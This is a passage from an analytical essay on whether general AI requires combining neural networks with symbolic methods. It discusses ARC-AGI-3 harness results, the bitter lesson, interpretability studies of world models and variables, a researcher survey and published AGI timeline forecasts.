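Every leading model scored below 1% at the launch. In September Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both at several levels of reasoning effort, with the cost of each whole run (rounded here to the nearest $100):

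| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The difference lies in what the model retains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

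OpenAI changed two settings for Sol. One kept its private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. The Provider Adapter harness gives Astra the same two features.

The adapter manages memory. It contains no rules about the games, no search program and no code interpreter, and the network still does all the exploring and planning. The widest definition of "neurosymbolic" would include ordinary code that saves and summarises text, but such code does nothing like Chollet's program search. The adapter is more relevant to the gap in long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5, though it only preserves what happened during one game.

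TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra with maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. The gap is striking, but the headline overstates the harness's role. Sol had the same kind of memory and scored 38.3%, although on a different set of games, so most of Astra's score depends on the model itself. TNW is right that many reports misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that harness.

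The table also shows that, oddly, Astra did twice as well in the standard harness with no reasoning effort as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible notes, which are what the standard harness keeps.

The foundation hasn't treated the adapter as cheating. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded to OpenAI's experiment with Sol by distinguishing general settings that every customer can use from harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He accepts general settings if the tester reports them along with the cost. An earlier test with Duke University shows the reason for excluding custom harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

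The symbolic part of Astra's play is in its notes. In one game Astra wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" as a plan for moving coloured mechanisms, and it listed which screen coordinates worked which control. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, finds it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic world models, but he adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is. The notes support his view that explicit symbols are useful. They are much weaker support for adding a separate symbolic system, because the same network wrote and read the notation and no program executed it.

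ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find a route, fight, predict patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened. This is a sophisticated form of loose integration. But the adapter's score was 99.9%, so the programs could hardly improve on it.

Results since October have added little. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the launch of Astra's successor to 17 November, and TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that this model was the first to reach 100%. A score of 100% with the standard harness would be a gain of 37 points and far more interesting than the same score with the adapter, which would be a gain of a tenth of a point.

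It is also unclear how new these games still are to the models. The format has been public since March, so companies can train on similar games without seeing the real ones. The Decoder describes a test of Claude Opus 5 on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less there than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Nobody seems to have published the same test for Astra. ARC Prize says that Astra's result doesn't prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

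### Necessity, efficiency and the value of combining

Results on the ARC puzzles weigh against the necessity premise. Chollet designed the puzzles to expose what neural networks lacked, and many people expected explicit program search to fill the gap. Single models now solve more than 90% of ARC-AGI-2, and better memory raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%. Advocates can still argue that training with checkers was necessary, or that harder problems will need program search. Either may be true, but the puzzles were supposed to test a different prediction.

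The case for symbolic methods is much stronger on efficiency. AlexNot costs roughly one six-thousandth as much per puzzle as NVARC and less than a millionth as much as Land's solver. But it leaves 87% of the puzzles unsolved, and its low cost doesn't make up for that when the answer matters. Part of the saving comes from designing a system for one narrow task, which is also why Vakde's whole training run cost 67 cents.

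Efficiency also depends on whether one counts actions or money. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, so it learned from less experience than people did. But its $17,300 bill would come to $128 a game even if it had covered all 135 games, and the semi-private set is only part of those. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

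Combining systems has repeatedly raised scores, most when the underlying model was weak, but better models have then overtaken the combinations. The gains also come from shallow combination, since AlexNot and NVARC pool their answers without either learning from the other. Extra components don't always help. In the 2026 Kaggle contest for ARC-AGI-3, one of the first prize-winning entries got its best score with all its additions switched off, according to ARC Prize (2026).

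Combining systems is probably most useful where computing power is scarce. Kaggle's limits prevent entrants from using a frontier model, so a solver that needs almost no computing power and finds a few extra answers is worth having. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) sets a target of 85% under those limits, nearly three times what AlexNot and NVARC reached together.

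## Whether larger networks learn symbolic reasoning by themselves

General-purpose models overtook solvers that people had designed for the ARC puzzles. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks this happens repeatedly in AI. If he is right, a large enough network may learn whatever reasoning it needs, making the symbolic part of the convergence claim unnecessary. Researchers have also looked inside trained networks to see whether anything like symbols has formed.

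### The bitter lesson, step by step

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looks back over 70 years of research on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, he writes, researchers built in what people know about the subject, and simpler methods with far more computation then beat them. In the 1970s, for example, some speech recognition teams programmed in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical models that had much less of this knowledge. His argument has four steps:

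1. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so researchers will eventually have far more of it than they planned for.
2. General methods, above all search and learning, keep improving as they get more computation.
3. Built-in human knowledge helps at first, but the benefit levels off and the knowledge then gets in the way.
4. Methods that rely on built-in knowledge therefore lose in the end.

The essay doesn't mention symbolic AI by name. Sutton made the connection in a Nature article of November 2025, which Scientific American reprinted. He said that the lesson still applies and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

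The first step is right, though cheaper chips explain only part of the growth in computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that the computing power of graphics processors per dollar doubles about every two and a half years, or grows about 1.3-fold a year. It later estimated that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Most of the difference comes from companies paying for bigger and longer training runs, and they can't raise their spending that fast forever. A phone or a household robot also has a fixed amount of computing power, and Marra and colleagues see such limits as one of the best opportunities for neurosymbolic methods.

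The second step holds better for learning than for search. An exhaustive search over n yes-or-no choices must try up to 2^n combinations, so doubling the computation allows only one more choice. Good solvers avoid most of this work by exploiting the problem's structure. Marra and colleagues note that SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true, can handle millions of variables. But *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) points out that search tends to run one step after another, so, like logic programs, it runs poorly on GPUs. Some of learning's lead over search may therefore be due to the hardware that happened to be available.

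Good evidence supports the first half of step three. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher at MIT, told Nature that a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to answer questions about the objects in a scene with 99% accuracy. Her neurosymbolic system needs 70,000 to reach the same accuracy, and still reaches 92% with 7,000.

The second half, that built-in knowledge later gets in the way, is harder to confirm. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compares two ways of supplying a symbolic program with its inputs: training a network specially for the task and prompting a large general-purpose model. Across five benchmarks, the advantage of special training shrank as the general-purpose models grew, although it remained large on some benchmarks. This resembles the bitter lesson, but it leaves open whether the symbolic program was still needed,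 because the prompted systems kept it. Built-in knowledge can still do harm when it is wrong, and Marra and colleagues warn that overly strict constraints can make a system worse.

The conclusion in step four is too strong if it means that all built-in structure loses. Sutton himself notes that modern vision networks use convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, learned without human games, but its designers gave it the rules. The winning systems therefore still had some built-in knowledge, though less than the systems they beat.

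Sutton is also less dogmatic about the bitter lesson than many people who quote it. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he called it an observation about one 70-year period that needn't hold for the next 70. He doesn't think it clearly favours language models, because they use huge amounts of human knowledge as well as computation. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, so he disagrees with people who cite the lesson as proof that bigger language models will reach AGI.

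### Symbolic machinery without hand-written knowledge

Advocates of neurosymbolic AI can best answer Sutton by disputing his description of the symbolic element as "manually crafted". His first example of a winning general method is the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It won by searching an enormous number of explicit moves under explicit rules, which is symbolic AI. The Nature article says the winning chess programs were fed lots of game data, but Sutton credits search in his essay. He names search as one of only two methods that seem to scale without limit.

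Other symbolic tools are just as general. A code interpreter can run programs on any subject, and Lean's kernel can check proofs in geometry or number theory without containing expert advice on how to find them. A language model can write the programs and proofs itself, and more computation lets it make more attempts. The bitter lesson is therefore a strong argument against a project like Cyc, whose database of common sense now holds more than 25 million axioms, but a very weak one against an interpreter.

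The history of game programs fits this distinction, because in both Stockfish and MuZero learning replaced human knowledge while the symbolic search remained. Scientific American gives Stockfish, the best chess program today, as a counterexample to Sutton because it combines a neural network with a tree of allowable moves. In 2024, its developers removed the last of its hand-written rules for judging positions but kept the search. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, learned its own model of how each game works and still used search.

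A weakness of this reply is that a general tool still needs someone to state the problem. The planner in the Tufts robot study needed a person to label its demonstrations, and a proof checker needs to be given the right theorem. Search may also not need a separate program. Patel points out that a reasoning model working on a mathematics problem can write that its approach is wrong and start again with another, which is a kind of search carried out in the model's own text.

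### Belle and Marcus against pure scaling

Belle and Marcus give six reasons to doubt that scaling is all AI needs. Neural networks are poor at reasoning that has several layers of structure. They need a lot of data, can't easily take in expert knowledge, and don't explain their predictions. They can't guarantee that an output obeys a constraint, and they do badly when conditions differ from those in training.

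Belle and Marcus base their argument for a separate symbolic part on logic, where a valid inference stays valid whatever names it contains. They think language models may excel at familiar tasks and still make mistakes when the details change. Since swapping symbols freely is a hallmark of logical reasoning, they conclude that a solver distinct from the language model looks "unavoidable".

The conclusion doesn't follow, because although reasoning may well require a system to substitute one symbol for another, a network could learn to do this. The six reasons also differ in how much they matter for AGI. People can't guarantee their conclusions and often can't explain them, so a system could share both faults and still match people. Networks do need more data than people, although it isn't obvious that logic is what lets a child learn from so little. Belle and Marcus also cite Marcus's complaint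 that relying on scaling creates economic and political problems, which could be true even if scaling works.

Sun (2026) argues more generally, in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, that explicit reasoning makes up for information that a simplified model of the world leaves out. A driver at a junction can't track every vehicle, so a traffic light reduces the situation to red, yellow or green, and the driver applies a simple rule. Self-driving cars that predicted every vehicle's path wouldn't need the light. Sun concludes that as models get richer, they need less explicit reasoning, and symbols remain useful mainly for giving AI systems requirements and letting people check what the systems do.

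This explanation works rather well for perception and driving, but it fails for mathematics and games. The rules of chess are complete, yet a player who knows them perfectly still has to work out what happens ten moves ahead. Likewise, the models that failed at the Tower of Hanoi had been given the complete rules. A richer model of the problem can't remove the need for this kind of reasoning. It is still unknown whether a network can do this reasoning internally.

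### The board inside the Othello network

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) gave the best-known evidence that networks build structured representations by themselves. The researchers trained a small language model to predict the next move in Othello, a board game in which a player places a disc on an 8 × 8 board and flips the opposing discs it traps. They trained it on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games and gave it neither the board nor the rules. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc.

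The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

They then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small separate classifier that predicts a fact, such as the colour of the disc on one square, from the network's internal numbers. The best probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so the probe alone can't explain the low error.

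To test whether the network used the board or merely produced it as a by-product, the researchers adjusted the internal numbers until the probe read one disc as the other colour. They then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 ordinary positions, the average number of wrong predictions fell from 2.68 without the change to 0.12 with it. Even on positions that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network was evidently using the board to choose its moves.

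Later work strengthened the result. The first probes had to be fairly complicated, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a much simpler probe works if it classifies discs as "mine" or "my opponent's" instead of black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found the board layout in all of them.

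These experiments show that a network can track a situation it isn't shown, but this falls short of symbolic reasoning. Othello's rules work on a board of any size, but this network can only output the squares of one board. It also learned inefficiently. A version trained on about 110,000 championship games still made an illegal prediction 5% of the time, while a person can learn the rules in a few minutes.

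There is also a dispute about the term "world model", which researchers use for two different things. *MetaOthello* (2026) distinguishes an internal record of the current situation from a model that predicts what an action will lead to. Sutton means the second kind when he denies that language models have a world model. He told Patel that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

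### The map inside the taxi network

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, got a much less encouraging result with taxi routes through Manhattan. They trained networks on sequences that gave a starting point, a destination and the turns between them. The most accurate network, which had learned from random wandering, chose legal turns 99% of the time. But the map the researchers drew from its routes contained streets that couldn't physically exist. Its routes also got much worse when the researchers forced the taxi off course at three-quarters of its turns.

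Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map from the network's outputs, although news reports, including the one in Transformer, described this as a look at the network's internal map. Bad routes can come from a bad internal map, but they can also come from errors in tracking the taxi's position on a good one.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the network trained on wandering routes and found the second problem. They could read the taxi's position from the network's internal numbers with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the network used this information, they subtracted the pattern for the taxi's real position, added the pattern for another intersection, and looked at the next turn. In a trial of 200 cases, the network chose the right turn for the new position 93% of the time. It never did so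 without the change, and did so 8% of the time when they added the pattern for a random intersection instead.

The researchers also tested prediction, which is closer to what Sutton means by a world model. They inserted the pattern for an intersection, gave the network a move, and recorded which intersection's pattern grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%. The network also had a kind of compass that pointed to the destination. When they disabled it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant goals.

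The network had a decent map but produced impossible streets because its patterns for different intersections overlapped. It stored patterns for 4,516 intersections in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and most of them lay in only about 244 dimensions. Completely separate patterns would be at 90 degrees to each other, but the average angle between an intersection's pattern and its nearest neighbour was 48.1 degrees. The cosine of that angle is about 0.67, so activating one intersection also activates its nearest neighbour at about two-thirds strength.

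On short trips, the correct signal was strong enough for this not to matter. The routes that Vafa and colleagues tested were much longer than most of those in training. As the taxi got further into a long trip with its goal still far away, the correct signal weakened and the noise grew, until the network sometimes acted as if the taxi were at a different intersection. Many of these errors didn't lead to illegal turns, because the network had stored intersections with the same legal turns close together. But 8.5% of the long rides included an illegal turn. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, that share fell to 2.7%.

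This reply applies only to the networks trained on random wandering. Those trained on the shortest routes, or on slightly noisy versions of them, had a good sense of direction but a poor map. Researchers could reliably read position from these networks at fewer than a fifth of intersections, and the networks almost never completed the test with forced detours. Shortest routes don't show what happens off the best path, so a network can predict them well without learning most of the map. A smaller network trained on random wandering also made fewer illegal turns than the large one, so the choice of data mattered more than size in these experiments.

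The taxi network therefore gives some support to both sides. It formed a map without help and used it. Belle and Marcus's argument gives little reason to expect this. But the network also confused intersections because their exits were alike, a mistake an ordinary lookup table never makes. Raju and Netrapalli blamed accumulating noise for the errors language models make in long calculations, and the taxi network's failures look like a related problem.

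### Variables inside language models

An Othello board and a street map are particular things, but logic also needs variables, which can stand for anything. For *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yukang Yang, Declan Campbell and colleagues looked for variables, mainly in a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters.

The researchers gave the model short patterns to complete. For example, after "dog car dog" and "tree pen tree", the correct completion of "sun cup" is "sun". This pattern is ABA, and other prompts used ABB. They chose the tokens at random, so the model couldn't rely on having seen them together before.

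They found three groups of attention heads, the parts of a network that fetch information from earlier tokens. Heads in the early layers label each word with its role, A or B, according to how it relates to the words around it. Heads in the middle layers use the earlier examples to predict which role comes next. Heads in the later layers then look up the word that has that role in the current example. A computer program handles a variable similarly, working with the name first and fetching the value afterwards.

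To test this causally, the researchers copied the output of particular heads from a run on one prompt into a run on another. If a head carried the role "A", copying its output should change the answer to the word in that role in the new prompt. This happened for the heads they had identified. Disabling those heads also made the model worse at the task.

This is the most direct evidence that a language model can acquire something like symbol manipulation from ordinary training. But the patterns are only three words long, so the experiment doesn't show that the roles stay distinct in a long argument with dozens of variables, or in one where a variable stands for another rule. The causal tests cover only the puzzle the researchers chose, and the model may handle other kinds of reasoning differently.

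Marcus argued in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that minds manipulate symbols and that researchers should ask how networks of neurons implement this. A network that has learned to use variables supports him on that point. It also weakens the case for attaching a separate solver, because the network has learned by itself some of what the solver would provide.

### Three possible outcomes

The symbolic parts of AI systems have three possible futures. They may stay necessary because no network performs as well without them. They may be useful but replaceable, like a calculator for someone who could do the sums on paper. Or networks may learn to do the same work themselves, so that a separate symbolic part adds almost nothing.

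The removal test can't separate these outcomes if it measures only accuracy, because a network with a large enough budget can sometimes make up for a missing tool. A fuller version would increase the plain network's computing budget until it was as accurate as the hybrid, if it ever was, and then compare the costs:

cost ratio = computation the network needs alone / computation the hybrid needs

The problems should be larger than those in training, and every hidden tool should be off.

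| Outcome | Accuracy of the network alone | Cost ratio in later generations |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Stays below the hybrid's at any budget tried | Can't be calculated |
| Useful but replaceable | Catches up | Stays well above 1 |
| Absorbed | Catches up | Falls to about 1 |

Even then, a network might pass by using shortcuts that fail on larger problems. Experiments like those on the Othello and taxi networks would help rule this out. If a network has learned a procedure, researchers should be able to find it in the network, change one part, and predict how the answers change.

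How useful symbolic tools remain will probably depend on the tool. A tool for exact arithmetic looks useful but replaceable. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by the school method takes 10,000 single-digit multiplications, which an interpreter finishes almost instantly and a language model would have to write out at length. Networks seem closer to absorbing the program search that Chollet expected ARC solvers to need, since single models now solve most of the puzzles, but nobody has published the cost comparison that would confirm this.

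Proof checking is the best candidate for a symbolic part that stays necessary, but more for reasons of trust than ability. Even if a network learned to check proofs perfectly, mathematicians would still want a small, separate program that they can inspect. Yang, who wants to merge existing symbol systems, similarly argues for building readable checkpoints into language models, because the reasoning a model writes out doesn't faithfully reflect the computation behind its answer. These are good reasons to keep symbolic parts, but they don't support the necessity premise that a system needs such parts to match people, because people don't have readable checkpoints either.

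## What the claim implies for when general AI arrives

AGI will probably take longer if it needs a part that nobody has invented than if it needs only more of what already exists. The convergence claim can therefore imply a later or earlier arrival, depending on what its supporters think is still missing.

### What researchers think is missing

The survey most often quoted on this question comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional body for AI researchers. AAAI (2025), published that March, had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students and two-thirds based mainly in universities. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, so fewer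 than 475 may have answered this question.

This result doesn't show what researchers should add to scaling, because someone who thinks world models are missing and someone who thinks logic is missing would have given the same answer. On a question closer to the convergence claim, 61.8% of respondents said human-level reasoning requires at least 50% symbolic techniques. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* called this a "strong consensus".

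The full breakdown looks much less like one:

| Minimum symbolic share | Respondents |
|---|---|
| A quarter or less | 38.2% |
| Half or more, but under three-quarters | 37.0% |
| Three-quarters or more | 24.8% |

The largest of these groups chose a quarter or less. Nobody chose an answer between a quarter and a half, probably because the form offered fixed choices. Slightly over 55% of respondents, or about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning, and 79% of those said the topic was relevant to their own research. The "consensus" therefore consists of about 160 of the 475 respondents, and most of those 160 probably work on reasoning.

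It is also unclear what the percentage measures. For example, AlphaGeometry's symbolic part accounts for less than a quarter of the system's arithmetic operations but more than half of its running time. Respondents may also have disagreed about what "symbolic" means. Only 23.7% thought a process has to use a formal system and a solver to count as reasoning, so many of those who wanted a large symbolic share apparently didn't have a solver in mind.

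The answers are also old. AAAI's panel prepared its report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were only starting to appear and before the Olympiad gold medals and the high scores on ARC-AGI-2. Those results don't show that the 76% were wrong, because much of the progress since then came from training models against checkers, which some respondents might count as a new approach. To find out, AAAI would have to repeat the survey and define "current approaches".

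The AAAI panel's chapter on embodied AI comes close to endorsing the multimodal part of the claim. It says that nobody can yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, but that "we may have some (or most?) of the building blocks required". The timeline could differ by decades depending on whether we have some or most of them.

Some well-known AI researchers also think something is missing, though few of them mean symbolic methods. An article in Transformer quotes Yann LeCun as saying, before he left Meta, that scaling language models won't be enough for human-level AI. He wants to add a world model. The same article quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", though he doesn't say there what the research should find.

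Demis Hassabis puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing for AGI at roughly 50%. In April 2026, he named continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as saying that today's systems can play Go at world-champion level but probably couldn't invent it. Symbolic methods are an obvious candidate for improving reasoning and consistency, but a much less obvious way to get continual learning or invention. His estimate of the chance that AGI needs neurosymbolic AI would therefore presumably be lower than 50%.

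### How the claim moves a forecast

An example with invented numbers shows how much the details matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI requires some form of neurosymbolic integration. If AGI doesn't require it, the forecaster gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2035. If AGI does require it and people still have to invent it, the chance is 25%. The overall forecast is:

chance of AGI by 2035 = 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 25% = 24% + 15% = 39%

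Someone who believes in scaling and sees no need for integration would forecast 60%. If they became partly convinced that integration is necessary, their forecast would fall by 21 points.

But the required integration may just be tool use, which is already common, so general AI would not have to wait for it. The 25% then rises to 60%, and so does the total. The necessity premise could then be true without affecting when general AI arrives.

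The claim can also lead someone to expect AGI sooner. A person who is sure that scaling will bring little further progress, and that the missing idea is unknown, might give AGI by 2035 a 25% chance. If Maykish and colleagues persuaded this person that the parts exist and mostly need combining, that estimate would rise towards 60%.

In this example, raising the probability that integration is necessary by ten points lowers the total by 3.5 points. Switching from an integration that people still have to invent to one they already have raises the total by 21 points. The kind of integration people mean therefore matters more for the date than whether AGI needs symbols at all, though advocates and critics spend much of their time arguing over the latter.

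AI systems might also help find the missing method. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who runs the non-profit Convergent Research, told Transformer that even if scaling up a model doesn't automatically solve continual learning, the model "might invent a way to solve continual learning". He doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks going outside the current paradigm will be too hard for language models. Others are betting on automated AI researchers within a year or two.

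The forecaster can include this possibility by splitting the 25%. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI systems become good enough researchers in time, and that this would raise the chance of AGI by 2035 from 25% to 55%. If integration is needed, the chance becomes 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 25% = 37%, and the overall chance rises to about 46%.

| State of the integration | AGI by 2035 if it isn't needed | AGI by 2035 if it is needed | Total |
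|---|---|---|---|
| People still have to invent it | 60% | 25% | 39% |
| AI systems may help to invent it | 60% | 37% | 46% |
| It is the tool use already under way | 60% | 60% | 60% |

This is a simplification. Automated researchers would also speed up ordinary progress, so the 60% should rise too. But AGI may need a missing idea unrelated to symbols, which would lower every figure in the table.

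There is some evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) discuss it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. They cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it has historically. METR wouldn't be surprised by a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI.

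If the search for a missing method doubled in speed, an idea ten years away would be five years away. But faster progress with known methods doesn't guarantee faster discovery of new ones. A researcher who adjusts an existing model can usually see quickly whether its scores improve, while a new approach often starts out worse than the one it might replace. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. An automated researcher rewarded for raising benchmark scores might well have abandoned world models.

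### What the published forecasts predict

Published forecasts of "AGI" differ by more than twenty years, partly because they are about different events.

| Forecaster | Made in | What has to happen | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
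| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, easier question | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, harder question | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AI has the full cognitive range of the human brain | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | "Superhuman AI Researcher" | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

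The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date is 2050, which very roughly implies a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts. Its harder question about general AI requires a single system that can, among other things, hold a long conversation involving images and sound and assemble a model car with a robot. Because this definition includes seeing, hearing and acting, the forecast depends on the multimodal half of the convergence claim, whether or not the symbolic half is right.

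The AI Futures milestone is narrower than AGI. Lifland and colleagues define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a system could still be bad at many other jobs. But the difference in definitions can't explain the whole gap between 2027 and 2050. If AI took over AI research in 2027, it would be odd if automating the remaining office jobs took another 23 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel must expect research automation to come later, or to achieve less.

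None of these forecasts has a separate estimate for a change of method. The institute's panelists and Metaculus users can account for a missing idea, but the published medians don't show how many did or how much time they allowed for it.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain how the AI Futures Project's explicit model predicts an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) the milestone requires.

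They first based this requirement on METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured in human working time) that an AI can complete at a given success rate. They admit that this method has "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from the uplift to get the gain, work out how fast the gain doubles, and extend the trend. In an invented example, if the uplift is 1.5 and the gain doubles every six months, the gain rises from 0.5 to 1, 2 and 4 after 6, 12 and 18 months. Engineers would then be working 2, 3 and 5 times as fast as they would without AI.

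In a model like this, a new method counts as one more improvement in algorithms. That is reasonable if new methods arrive regularly and each gives a moderate boost. It would fail if AGI needed something that progress on the current trend could never supply, because the projection would not account for that obstacle.

A defender can point out that the trend has already continued through one change of method. Reasoning models, which developers train with checkers, appeared in 2024, and METR's time horizon has grown faster since then. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimated doubling time of that horizon from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

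The strongest criticism is that the trend measures performance on benchmark tasks rather than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that real research work is messier than benchmark tasks and that AI handles much shorter pieces of it. Between June and October 2026, the length of real task that OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart implied. He blames a selection effect, since a benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark, and these tend to be clear-cut. Training with automatic checkers has the same limit, so a model may improve fastest at the kind of task that the forecasters count.

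Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic because, he says, the company hasn't published enough, while the METR estimate behind the 2027 forecast is about Anthropic. So each side may be right about the companies it looked at. Comparable figures from all three companies would do more to settle the disagreement than another extrapolation.

Other observers shortened their forecasts after METR's estimate, though not always as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, and he warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move the date dramatically.

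Hassabis has changed his forecast more than most. Tom's Guide reports that in December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he expected it in two to three years. The earliest date in his forecast had moved about two years closer, and the latest about six. He told Big Technology that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs, but also that existing techniques have plenty of room to improve. If he still thinks big ideas may well be missing, he must expect people or machines to find them quickly. Someone can therefore believe that ideas are missing and still expect AGI soon.

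### Announcements that AGI is already here

In September 2026 two executives suggested that general AI had already arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports Huang's reaction to the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In his post, printed in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, Huang says that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more would soon be online. He gives no other argument. Huang's company sells the processors, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was his second such declaration that year.

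Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was a little more careful. He said people may eventually look back on this period as when AGI was created, potentially with Astra, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

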